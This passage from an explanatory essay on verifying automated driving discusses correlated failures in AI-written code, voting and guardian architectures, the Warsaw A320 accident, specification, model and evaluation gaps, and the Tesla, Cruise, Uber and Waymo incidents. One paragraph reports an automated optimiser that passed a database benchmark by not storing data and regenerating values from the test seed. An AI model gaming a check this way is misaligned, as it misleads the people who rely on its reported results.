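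The agents did well individually, and 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if their failures were independent. Using a different language or a different company's agent did not reliably prevent shared failures. 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different agents.

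Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and simulated a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. They describe this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the experiment. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so most of the improvement came from outvoting a single program. Voting was much less effective against shared faults. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, mostly on the same inputs. There are 5,406 groups that contain at least two of those 18, and 5,452 groups failed at least once. It seems that a group failed almost exactly when it contained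 at least two of these programs.

The family's mistake concerned two of the 15 conditions, which require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, so the program can wrongly report that they do not fit.

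Ron and colleagues trace the joint failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous, but these are different problems. The circle conditions are hard, but a careful reader can tell what they require. Two other conditions, which involve angles, are ambiguous because the specification doesn't settle which of two ways to measure the angle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they give different answers in extremely close cases because of the specification's tolerance for comparing numbers. Better programmers would get the circle conditions right, but they couldn't resolve the ambiguity about angles, because only the specification's writer can decide which method is intended.

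A broader experiment found smaller benefits from voting. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded the programs that failed three basic tests. A single remaining program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. A majority vote of three raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%.

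To separate the effect of voting from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much each group would have gained from voting if its members had failed independently, and what fraction of that gain it achieved. The fraction was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. It fell to 0.27 and 0.24 when all the versions came from the same model, and rose to 0.59 and 0.69 for the best pairing of two models. Rewording the instructions made hardly any difference. The strongest pair of models was 97% reliable together, but the better of the two was 98% reliable alone, so a developer with access to that model would have got better results without voting.

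Failures that looked different also often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. The researchers read the code and found that most contained the same reasoning error about the layout of a grid.

The twelve models did not include the most capable ones available, and the stronger models in the study shared fewer failures with the rest. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. Coding mistakes, shared or not, may well become rare. But a program that follows its specification perfectly reproduces every error in it, so specification errors should cause a growing share of the remaining failures as coding improves. A similar shift occurred within a single experiment that Bishop describes, on reactor shutdown programs at Karlsruhe. Specification errors caused 12 of the 104 faults found overall,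 but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing.

### Scoring against the same specification

These experiments count a failure when a program's output differs from that of an oracle, a reference that defines the right answer. Ron and colleagues' oracle is another program written from the same missile specification, and they checked this program with 82 tests of their own. If the specification had mistakenly required a launch against passenger aircraft, the oracle would have ordered one. All 48 programs could then have matched it on every input, and the researchers would have recorded no failures. They state that they measured coding faults relative to a fixed specification and a fixed oracle.

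Nogueira and colleagues removed specification problems even more thoroughly. They chose contest problems because these have precise statements and a single correct behaviour, and they excluded six that allowed several valid outputs. They regard this as a best case for independence and expect real software, whose requirements are ambiguous and change, to do no better. Their figure of 0.43 therefore measures how much programmers share coding mistakes when the specification is unambiguous, which is seldom true in driving.

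An oracle can be wrong or arbitrary. On the ambiguous angle conditions, some programs written with a Gemini model counted as failures because they measured the angle differently from the oracle, although the specification permitted either method. In the reactor project, the researchers had treated their final programs as perfect. When they later compared these programs with new versions, they found a shared fault that had gone undetected because the acceptance test was incorrect.

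Several teams working from one specification help to find its defects, because they read it closely and ask questions. Bishop reports an average of 150 questions per team in one experiment and 11 in a later one that used an improved procedure. But people ask about text that is vague, incomplete or contradictory, and a requirement can be wrong without having any of those faults. Bishop warns that too much reliance on diverse software could lead to "high conformity to the wrong specification", and suggests that it may make more sense to build protective systems that work in different ways. Some early experiments gave the teams separately written specifications, but these may not describe the same task.

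### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Voting becomes harder when more than one answer is acceptable. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching a junction. The signalling system may stop either train, so two correct programs can disagree, but the system must still make a single consistent choice. A car has this problem almost continuously. One planner might pass a parked van closely at low speed, another might swing wider, and a third might wait behind it. A passenger might be happy with any of these plans, even though no two agree. Averaging the paths does not help, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right can go straight through it.

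Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposes an alternative to voting for such cases. Its design has three parts. The Primary produces an answer, such as the shape of the lane or a path for the car. The Guardian only checks whether that answer is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the answer from the Fallback, a second complete system.

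For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the lidar is the Fallback, and the decision is whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, they form a majority and the car follows them. If they disagree, the lidar's answer must match one of theirs, and the car follows that majority.

For other decisions, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, state a theorem. If each part fails with probability at most ε, and independently of the others, the combined system's error is of the order of ε². When all three probabilities equal ε, the exact figure follows from the three ways in which the car can end up with a wrong answer:

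- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its answer, with probability ε².
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian correctly rejects its answer, and the Fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The Primary is right, the Guardian wrongly rejects its answer, and the Fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).

These add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, exactly the formula for the two-out-of-three vote.

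The arithmetic is the same as in a vote, but when the output is a path or a lane, the system does not compare the Primary's answer with the Fallback's. The Guardian's validity test is now the criterion for accepting an answer, so someone has to write that test or train a network to apply it. For a yes-or-no question, the Guardian could simply compare its own answer with the one it was checking.

At some roadworks, the old white lines are still visible but cones direct traffic to the left of them. If the Guardian checks only that a path lies between painted lines, it will accept a Primary path that follows the old lines into the closed lane. The Fallback may have interpreted the cones correctly, but the car never uses its path. If the Primary follows the cones instead, the Guardian rejects a good path and hands control to a Fallback that may be worse. Independence between the three parts does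 not help in either case, because the Guardian applies its test correctly and the fault is in the test's definition of a valid path.

Simulations of a related design suggest how much a check can alter a car's driving. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a machine-learned planner with a layer that tests each trajectory and substitutes a fallback if the trajectory fails. The layer usually replaced a trajectory because it went off the drivable surface, met the predicted path of another road user or left too small a gap. With the layer switched on, collisions fell by 95% and close calls by 40%, but passive driving, such as hanging back when the car could have gone, increased by 29.5%. Whether the extra hesitation is acceptable depends on how people want the car to drive, which the layer's tests were not designed to measure.

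### Perception errors and driving-policy errors

A vote on whether there is a car ahead differs from a vote on whether to give way to it, a distinction Mobileye makes in its account of its safety methodology. Perception has a ground truth. Two people looking at the same road will agree on whether there is a car in front, so engineers can count how often the system gets it wrong. Driving policy, which decides what to do next, often has no ground truth. At a junction, one person may think it safer to yield, while another thinks it safer to go and avoid blocking traffic. People also tend to judge these decisions after an accident, when they know the outcome.

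In perception, a vote combines several pieces of evidence about one fact. If the channels' errors are nearly independent, agreement makes it much more likely that the channels are right. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* design is meant to achieve this independence. Its camera channel and radar-lidar channel each build a complete model of the surroundings, instead of merging their readings into one. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) separates the methods further. It uses a voter among several AI perception models and adds a perception path without AI for scenes unlike anything in the training data.

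Even in perception, someone has to decide which errors count. When measuring its failure rate, Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. This sensibly excludes a misjudged parked car on the far side of the road, but it also makes the count depend on a judgment about what driving is acceptable. A detection error that caused a harsh, frightening stop would not count if there was no crash.

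The meaning of a vote on driving policy depends on how the versions came to differ. If three versions all apply the same rule about how large a gap in traffic is sufficient, a unanimous vote shows only that they applied it properly. If the three teams chose their own rules and the vote is two to one for going, the result is some evidence of what developers consider reasonable. But the sample is only three teams, a different choice of teams could have reversed the result, and no fact about the junction makes the majority right.

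Mobileye argues that regulators must define reasonable risk, and does not propose to settle such questions by voting. It gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. The safest car would crawl along it in case a child on an electric bike shot out, but it would block traffic, and no human drives like that. Unlike reducing perception errors, making the driving policy more cautious doesn't always improve the car. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that a low accident rate is necessary but insufficient, and that a company must be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Mobileye draws that line using the formal rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

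In practice, a single vote often combines the two kinds of question. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, three subsystems vote on whether a situation is "dangerous", which depends on both the positions of nearby road users and the definition of danger. If all three agree that the car may pass a cyclist, that is good evidence of where the cyclist is, but not of how much room the definition should require.

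### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. Its automatic systems had delayed most of the braking because the aircraft did not meet their conditions for being on the ground.

An aircraft must prevent its braking devices from operating in flight. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift after touchdown. On this A320, they would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots (133 kilometres an hour). The engines could produce reverse thrust only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, based on wheel speed. The pilots could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers.

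Each condition is a reasonable sign that an aircraft has landed, but at Warsaw they all failed at the same time. The crew had been warned of sudden wind changes and were flying faster than usual, with a strong tailwind. They banked slightly to correct for a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first, 770 metres along the runway. The left gear compressed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) calculates that when the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying about 49.5 tonnes, leaving only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Leyman thinks the tyres were also sliding on a film of water, which kept the wheels from turning fast enough to meet the other conditions. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

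The A320 had redundant flight-control computers. Three computers control its spoilers, according to an account at the University of Bielefeld, and Bishop describes Airbus's flight-control design as pairs of dissimilar computers, in which one monitors the other and the pair shuts down if they disagree. Although this isn't a two-out-of-three vote, it protects against the same kinds of fault. No such fault had occurred at Warsaw, and the investigators found the aircraft serviceable. The left shock absorber was uncompressed for those nine seconds, so any number of correctly working channels would have agreed that the condition did not hold. They would have been right about the shock absorber, but the crew needed to brake an aircraft that was already running along the ground.

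How much the condition contributed to the accident is a separate question. The official investigation gave the crew's decisions as the cause, and treated the design of the braking systems as a limit on what they could do. Leyman, formerly responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, modelled the landing to see what would have changed the outcome. He calculates that if the systems had responded to one main gear and the nose wheel, as on the larger A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just within the runway. If the tyres had also gripped normally, it would have needed 2,510 metres. But a slower approach or a drier runway would also have prevented the accident, and he argues that it is not useful to single out one cause. Höhl and Ladkin, whose analysis the University of Bielefeld published, found that the official report's list of causes omitted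 some causal factors that appeared in the body of the report.

Leyman's figures also show that a condition that works in expected circumstances can have very little margin outside them. He estimates that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. When pilots feared sudden wind changes, Lufthansa's manual allowed them to add 20 knots, while Airbus's allowed 15. Lufthansa's limit left a margin of three knots in weather where gusts were likely. The braking condition and the airline's procedure were each defensible, but comparing the computers with one another could not have revealed that the two fitted together badly.

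A channel that used a different condition to detect landing might have revealed the problem. The flight recorder shows that the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read zero as soon as the right gear touched. A computer that used this reading to detect landing would have disagreed with the others for nine seconds, although the designers would still have had to decide which computer to trust.

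## Kinds of gap between a criterion and intended behaviour

The lidar certificate and the braking condition at Warsaw have opposite faults. The certificate can let a car drive at a thin pole, while the condition withheld braking from an aircraft that needed it. Both faults can be described with two sets: C, the behaviours that the criterion allows, and I, the behaviours that the people entitled to judge the driving would accept. A behaviour here means an action together with its situation, because driving at 50 kilometres an hour is acceptable on a clear road but not in front of a wall.

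A false acceptance is a behaviour in C but outside I. A false rejection is a behaviour in I but outside C. The specification gap consists of both, and it closes only when C and I are the same set. When a car proposes to drive on, the lidar certificate gives an example of every combination:

| | People would accept driving on | People would object |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion admits it | Empty lane | Thin pole in the lane (false acceptance) |
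| Criterion excludes it | Paper bag in the lane (false rejection) | Wall across the lane |

Tightening a criterion removes behaviours from C, which can only reduce the number of false acceptances and increase the number of false rejections. A criterion that admitted nothing would produce no false acceptances, but a moving car must always take some action. When a monitor blocks one action, the car takes another, usually braking, and braking hard for a paper bag on a busy motorway may itself fall outside I. A false rejection can therefore also be dangerous, as it was at Warsaw.

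The sets show which behaviours a criterion misjudges, but not how often they occur or how much harm they do. The boundary of I is also unclear, because people disagree about how a car should drive. Krentsel and colleagues leave the decision to those with the authority to judge the system's behaviour, settle trade-offs and revise the requirements, who may be its users or their delegates. For a car on a public road, someone still has to decide how much weight to give the passenger, the pedestrian and the regulator.

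### The specification, model and evaluation gaps

Comparing C with I assumes that the check works perfectly and that the road is as the designers expected. Either assumption can be wrong, so Krentsel and colleagues define two more gaps in addition to the specification gap. They call the specification gap the "requirement gap". The lidar certificate has all three gaps.

| Gap | What differs | Example from the lidar certificate |
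|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | The criterion and the intended behaviour | The criterion permits obstacles narrower than the spacing limit, such as a pole |
| Model gap | The conditions the proof assumes and the conditions on the road | The proof assumes that obstacles block laser light, which clear glass might not do |
| Evaluation gap | What the check accepts and what the criterion permits | The six rules can pass an obstacle 0.28 metres tall when the stated property excludes anything above 0.25 |

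Any of the three gaps can make a check pass behaviour that people would reject, so a bad outcome on the road is not enough to identify which gap caused it. The gaps also need different remedies. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap for a fixed criterion and fixed assumptions, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that the other two are closed.

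Narrowing the specification gap may not narrow the model gap, and vice versa. Krentsel and colleagues illustrate this with an automated optimiser that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. It produced a program that was about six times faster but no longer saved the values. The program kept only the starting number from which the benchmark generated its test data, and regenerated each value on request. The written requirements did not include keeping whatever users put in the store, which was a specification gap. The benchmark used predictable values, which real users don't, and that was a model gap. Unpredictable test data would have exposed this program without supplying the missing requirement, and adding the requirement would not have made the test data representative.

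The model gap covers assumptions about the conditions of use, such as how well a car's tyres grip, and assumptions about the check, such as that pedestrians in a simulator move like real ones. If the simulated pedestrians move differently, a pass in the simulator predicts little about how the car will behave on the street.

A false acceptance may do no harm, because the situation in which the car would misbehave may never arise, or another safeguard may prevent the misbehaviour. A car can also misbehave without a false acceptance if the roads or people's wishes change after the check.

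### Jackson and Zave's scheme

Software engineers drew similar distinctions in the 1990s. Zave says that she and Michael Jackson (not the Jackson who led *Certified Control*) developed a framework for requirements in papers from 1992 and 1997. Their framework separates the machine, the computer system to be built, from the environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Requirements concern only the environment. People want aircraft to stop and pedestrians to survive, and they care about the software only as a means to those ends.

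The framework uses three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, describes what people want to be true in the environment.
- The domain knowledge, K, describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine must do where it meets the environment.

The specification is adequate if

K and S together imply R.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

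The reverse thrust at Warsaw fits the scheme well. The requirement was that reverse thrust should be available when the aircraft was running along the runway and never in flight. The specification made it available exactly when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. The domain knowledge linking the two was that both shock absorbers are compressed on the runway and not in flight. If that is true, the specification meets the requirement, but at Warsaw it was false for nine seconds.

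By this account, the Warsaw accident involved a model gap. But an engineer who took the compressed shock absorbers as the criterion would find a specification gap, because that criterion excluded braking the crew needed. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ in whether the criterion describes sensor signals or the world. A criterion about sensor signals is easy to check but builds in assumptions about the world. A criterion about the world is closer to what people want, but a computer can check it only by relying on separate assumptions of this kind.

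Anyone making a diagnosis therefore has to state which sentence they treat as the criterion. For a driving system, the natural choice is the company's rule for how the car should behave in traffic. Beliefs about sensors, maps and other people are then part of the model.

The implication can also fail when all the domain knowledge is true, because someone has reasoned badly. The missing row deviation in the lidar argument was a mistake of this kind. A requirement can also misstate what people want. The formula starts from R as written, so an engineer could satisfy it perfectly and still build a car that nobody would accept.

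### Omission, ambiguity, conflict and change

Krentsel and colleagues name four ways a written requirement can differ from what people want. Their examples concern computer networks and databases, but each has a counterpart in driving.

- Omission: the criterion leaves something out, as the lidar certificate leaves out narrow poles.
- Ambiguity: people read the same words differently. One team might take "give cyclists plenty of room" to mean one metre and another might take it to mean two.
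- Conflict: two requirements clash and nothing settles which comes first. A car that must stay 1.5 metres from a cyclist and must never cross a solid line may be stuck behind that cyclist for miles.
- Change: the criterion used to match what people wanted and no longer does. Residents might tolerate ten robotaxis that hesitate at every junction during a trial, and object when there are a thousand.

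The source of a gap affects how easily a vote could expose it. An ambiguous sentence may lead separate teams to write programs that disagree, as happened with some of the faults in the reactor shutdown project. If the text omits something and all the teams follow it, their programs agree. A conflict between two rules may surface when a team has to choose one, but the vote won't expose it if every team makes the same choice. If people change their minds about the intended behaviour after the programs are written, the old programs still agree with each other.

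To find which gap caused a real failure, an investigator has to compare the rule, the conditions and what the car did. If the car broke its own rule in conditions the designers had allowed for, the software has an ordinary defect, and any check that passed the software has an evaluation gap. If the car followed the rule in those conditions and people still object, the fault is in the specification. If the conditions differed from the designers' assumptions in a way that mattered, there is a model gap. The investigator needs to know the rule to make this comparison, and companies rarely publish their rules until something has gone wrong.

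### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla gave early users of its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software a function that let the car roll through some stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) sets out seven conditions for it:

- The user had switched the function on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where traffic from every direction has to stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) an hour.
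- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- It had sufficient visibility as it approached.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, discussed the function with Tesla twice in January 2022. Tesla then decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function through a software update. In its recall notice, NHTSA identifies the problem as the function itself, because the car may go through an all-way stop without first stopping. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function, but accepted that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

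No part of the car had malfunctioned. Under the heading for the cause of the defect, Tesla described the design and its seven conditions. A certificate proving that all seven were met would have been valid at every rolling stop, and three software versions written from the same list would all have voted to roll. The criterion allowed behaviour that the regulator would not accept, so this is a specification gap with no accompanying fault.

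The source of the gap is less certain, because Tesla did not explain in the recall report why it had added the function. Omission is unlikely, since someone had to write the exception deliberately. More plausibly, the gap came from a conflict between obeying the letter of the law and driving as many people do at an empty junction. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to the recall by writing that "there were no safety issues". The people who had switched the function on presumably didn't object to it either. If only their judgement counted, the rolling stop would lie inside I and there would be no gap. There is a gap because a car on a public road also has to satisfy the law and the other people at the junction.

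A second recall, in 2023, is harder to classify because Tesla did not report the cause. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Tesla conceded that certain manoeuvres could infringe "local traffic laws or customs", such as changing out of a turn-only lane to carry straight on. A specification is likely to omit some customs, because they vary from town to town and are often unwritten. The cars may have been following their rules, as they were at the stop signs, or they may have misread the lane markings.

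### Cruise's pull-over after a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

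Cruise designed its cars to respond to a collision in a way that would keep further risk and disruption low. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would in many cases pull over out of traffic, and in others stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Neither response is always right, because a car that stays in a live lane may cause another crash, and one that moves may injure someone it has already hit.

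Cruise (2024) filed an analysis of the crash with California's utilities regulator. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, conducted the analysis and found that the software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and just before the collision the lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car. This classification made the car pull over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

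The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this manoeuvre should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car set off again and reached 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped for good only after its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other wheels, which the software treated as a malfunction.

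Cruise's rule required the car to stay stationary after this kind of collision, and the company acknowledged in its recall report that pulling over was not "the desired post-collision response". So the dragging resulted mainly from an ordinary fault, in which the car misjudged where the pedestrian was and broke the rule. The wrong map was also a model gap. Cruise had released the software, so its tests must have failed to cover this situation, which is an evaluation gap. Better detection of pedestrians close to the car could have prevented the dragging without changing what Cruise wanted its cars to do.

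There may also have been a specification gap. Exponent observes that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and investigated before moving. A rule that matched this behaviour would keep a car still whenever it had struck a person and lost track of them, whichever side the impact seemed to be on. If Cruise had no such rule, the gap was an omission. The public version of the analysis does not show whether Cruise had one, because much of the collision protocol is redacted.

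The first impact is weaker evidence of any gap. To avoid it, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane, but it started 0.25 seconds beforehand. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, though it listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might end up in its lane as a contributing factor. The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a crash between them, but its planner did not account for where such a crash might send her.

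Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 to 100 million miles. People would reject both the dragging, which is extremely rare and gravely injured someone, and the rolling stop, which was routine and had no known victims.

### Uber and the pedestrian in Tempe

An omission in the system's design explains less of the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, than the usual account suggests. Investigators correctly found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019), meaning people who cross away from a marked crossing.

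On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crossing. The car was under computer control, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. It approached at about 45 miles an hour and hit her at 39. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

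The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted movement. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then usually gave it a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, generally had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's previous positions to predict its path. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no explicit goal either. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it ignored the positions recorded before the change.

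| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
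| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so its treatment of pedestrians away from crossings never applied to her. Even if it had, she might have been safe. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, notes that the software could predict such a pedestrian's path from her observed speed, provided that it kept recognising her as a pedestrian. Perception failed first. The car detected something moving across the road 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of the object. Each change was far more damaging because the software was designed to discard the object's previous positions, and with them the evidence that it was moving.

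Arizona law makes pedestrians yield to vehicles away from crossings, but also requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". Uber's training included jaywalking pedestrians, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians while the cars drove themselves. So people in the company knew the car ought to handle jaywalkers, but the part of the software that assigned goals still didn't account for them. This omission may also have affected how well the system recognised people in the middle of a road, but the NTSB's timeline isn't enough to tell.

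Uber had designed the car to behave as it did in the final 1.2 seconds. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. In this case it could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the impact.

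Most people would want a car to brake hard even if that only made a collision less severe, and Uber later changed the software to do so, so the criterion differed from intended behaviour in that respect. But the design relied on the operator to watch the road and brake in time. She had been looking down towards her phone, and records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The design's assumption about her was false, which is a model gap. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

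The one-second delay probably mattered less than the earlier errors. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within the software's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 miles an hour to about 35. The car needed to predict the woman's path sooner. Volvo had built the car with its own automatic braking, but the car switched this off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In simulations of the crash, Volvo's system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

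Before Uber resumed testing, it changed its software. The new version could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road even where there was no crossing, kept previous positions when a classification changed, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because the simulation tested a complete new version of the software, it shows that the changes worked together but not which of them was needed.

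The Tempe crash involved an unstable classifier, a poor design decision about previous positions, a false assumption about the operator and a criterion that left out an ordinary kind of pedestrian. Calling it a specification failure covers only the criterion, which is the easiest part to describe. Fixing the criterion alone would have let the software assign pedestrians a new goal, but the software would still have classified this pedestrian as a bicycle.

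### Waymo, school buses and closed freeway lanes

Two Waymo cases show that an outcome reveals little without the car's records and rules. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. Waymo recalled its software that December. California later barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

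The intended behaviour is in little doubt. Drivers must stop for a school bus showing its flashing red lights and stop sign, keep out of closed lanes and wait behind a police block. Waymo also checks every proposed trajectory against traffic law, so these manoeuvres presumably passed that check.

Any of the three gaps could be the reason. At the bus, the car might have failed to detect the stop sign on the bus's side (a perception fault), or detected it and followed a rule that allowed it to proceed after a pause (a specification gap). Or the bus might have been standing at an angle at which the designers wrongly assumed the car could see the sign (a model gap). On the freeway, the cars might have missed the cones, relied on a map that showed the lanes as open, or lacked a rule for police cars spread across the road.

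All of these explanations fit what the cars did. Choosing between them requires knowing what each car had detected and which rule it applied. This would also show whether redundancy could help, because independent sensors might outvote one that had missed the stop sign, but channels that share a faulty rule cannot correct it.

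## Writing correct driving down as a formal criterion

An investigator could settle cases like these much faster if every company published exact rules for its cars. Writing such rules means replacing phrases like "a safe distance" with conditions that a program can check. Mobileye's engineers have done this for the general duty to take care on the road, and several research groups have done it for parts of traffic law. Their formulas are precise, but people still had to choose the numbers, exceptions and priorities that determine how the car drives.

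### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Mobileye's mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* builds it on five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Mobileye's engineers wanted this interpretation to agree with how people understand the law and to let a car drive with reasonable agility. They also wanted to be able to prove that a car complies with it.

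The rule against hitting a car from behind shows how a duty becomes a formula. Two cars are driving along a single lane. In the worst case that the engineers consider, the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is speeding up. The rear car takes a moment to respond and then brakes, perhaps less sharply than the front car. To stop without a collision, it needs an initial gap of at least

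*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* the front car's speed and ρ the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* while it responds and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap that the rear car needs.

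Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour). The front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² for a response time of 0.5 seconds before braking. The rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 metres per second before it brakes. The front car stops in 56.3 metres.

| Rear car's minimum braking, *b* | Rear car's braking distance | Required gap | Gap in seconds |
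|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 124.0 m | about 83 m | 2.8 |
| 6 m/s² | 82.7 m | about 42 m | 1.4 |

The choice of *b* therefore changes the gap by a factor of two. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required distance, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour at the longer gap and about 2,300 at the shorter one.

### The proper response and the claim about accidents

RSS also defines a proper response for when the gap becomes too short. During its response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a*. It must then brake at no less than *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It must not set off again while the gap is unsafe.

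The proof that this prevents a collision works by induction. It starts when the gap is safe, and no collision can happen while the gap stays safe. At the instant the gap becomes too short, it is still just long enough for the proper response to succeed, because the engineers defined the safe distance that way. The car therefore reaches either a safe gap or a standstill without hitting anything, and the same argument applies from there.

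The argument holds whether *b* is 4 or 6. A company can halve its following distance by changing that one number, and the theorem will still hold, so choosing the number means judging how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the engineers set *b* to 6 m/s², but on a wet road the car can brake at only 4. It is following at 42 metres when the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car will hit the front car just after the front car has stopped, at about 18 metres per second (65 kilometres an hour). A monitor that used the formula would have accepted the gap until the front car braked.

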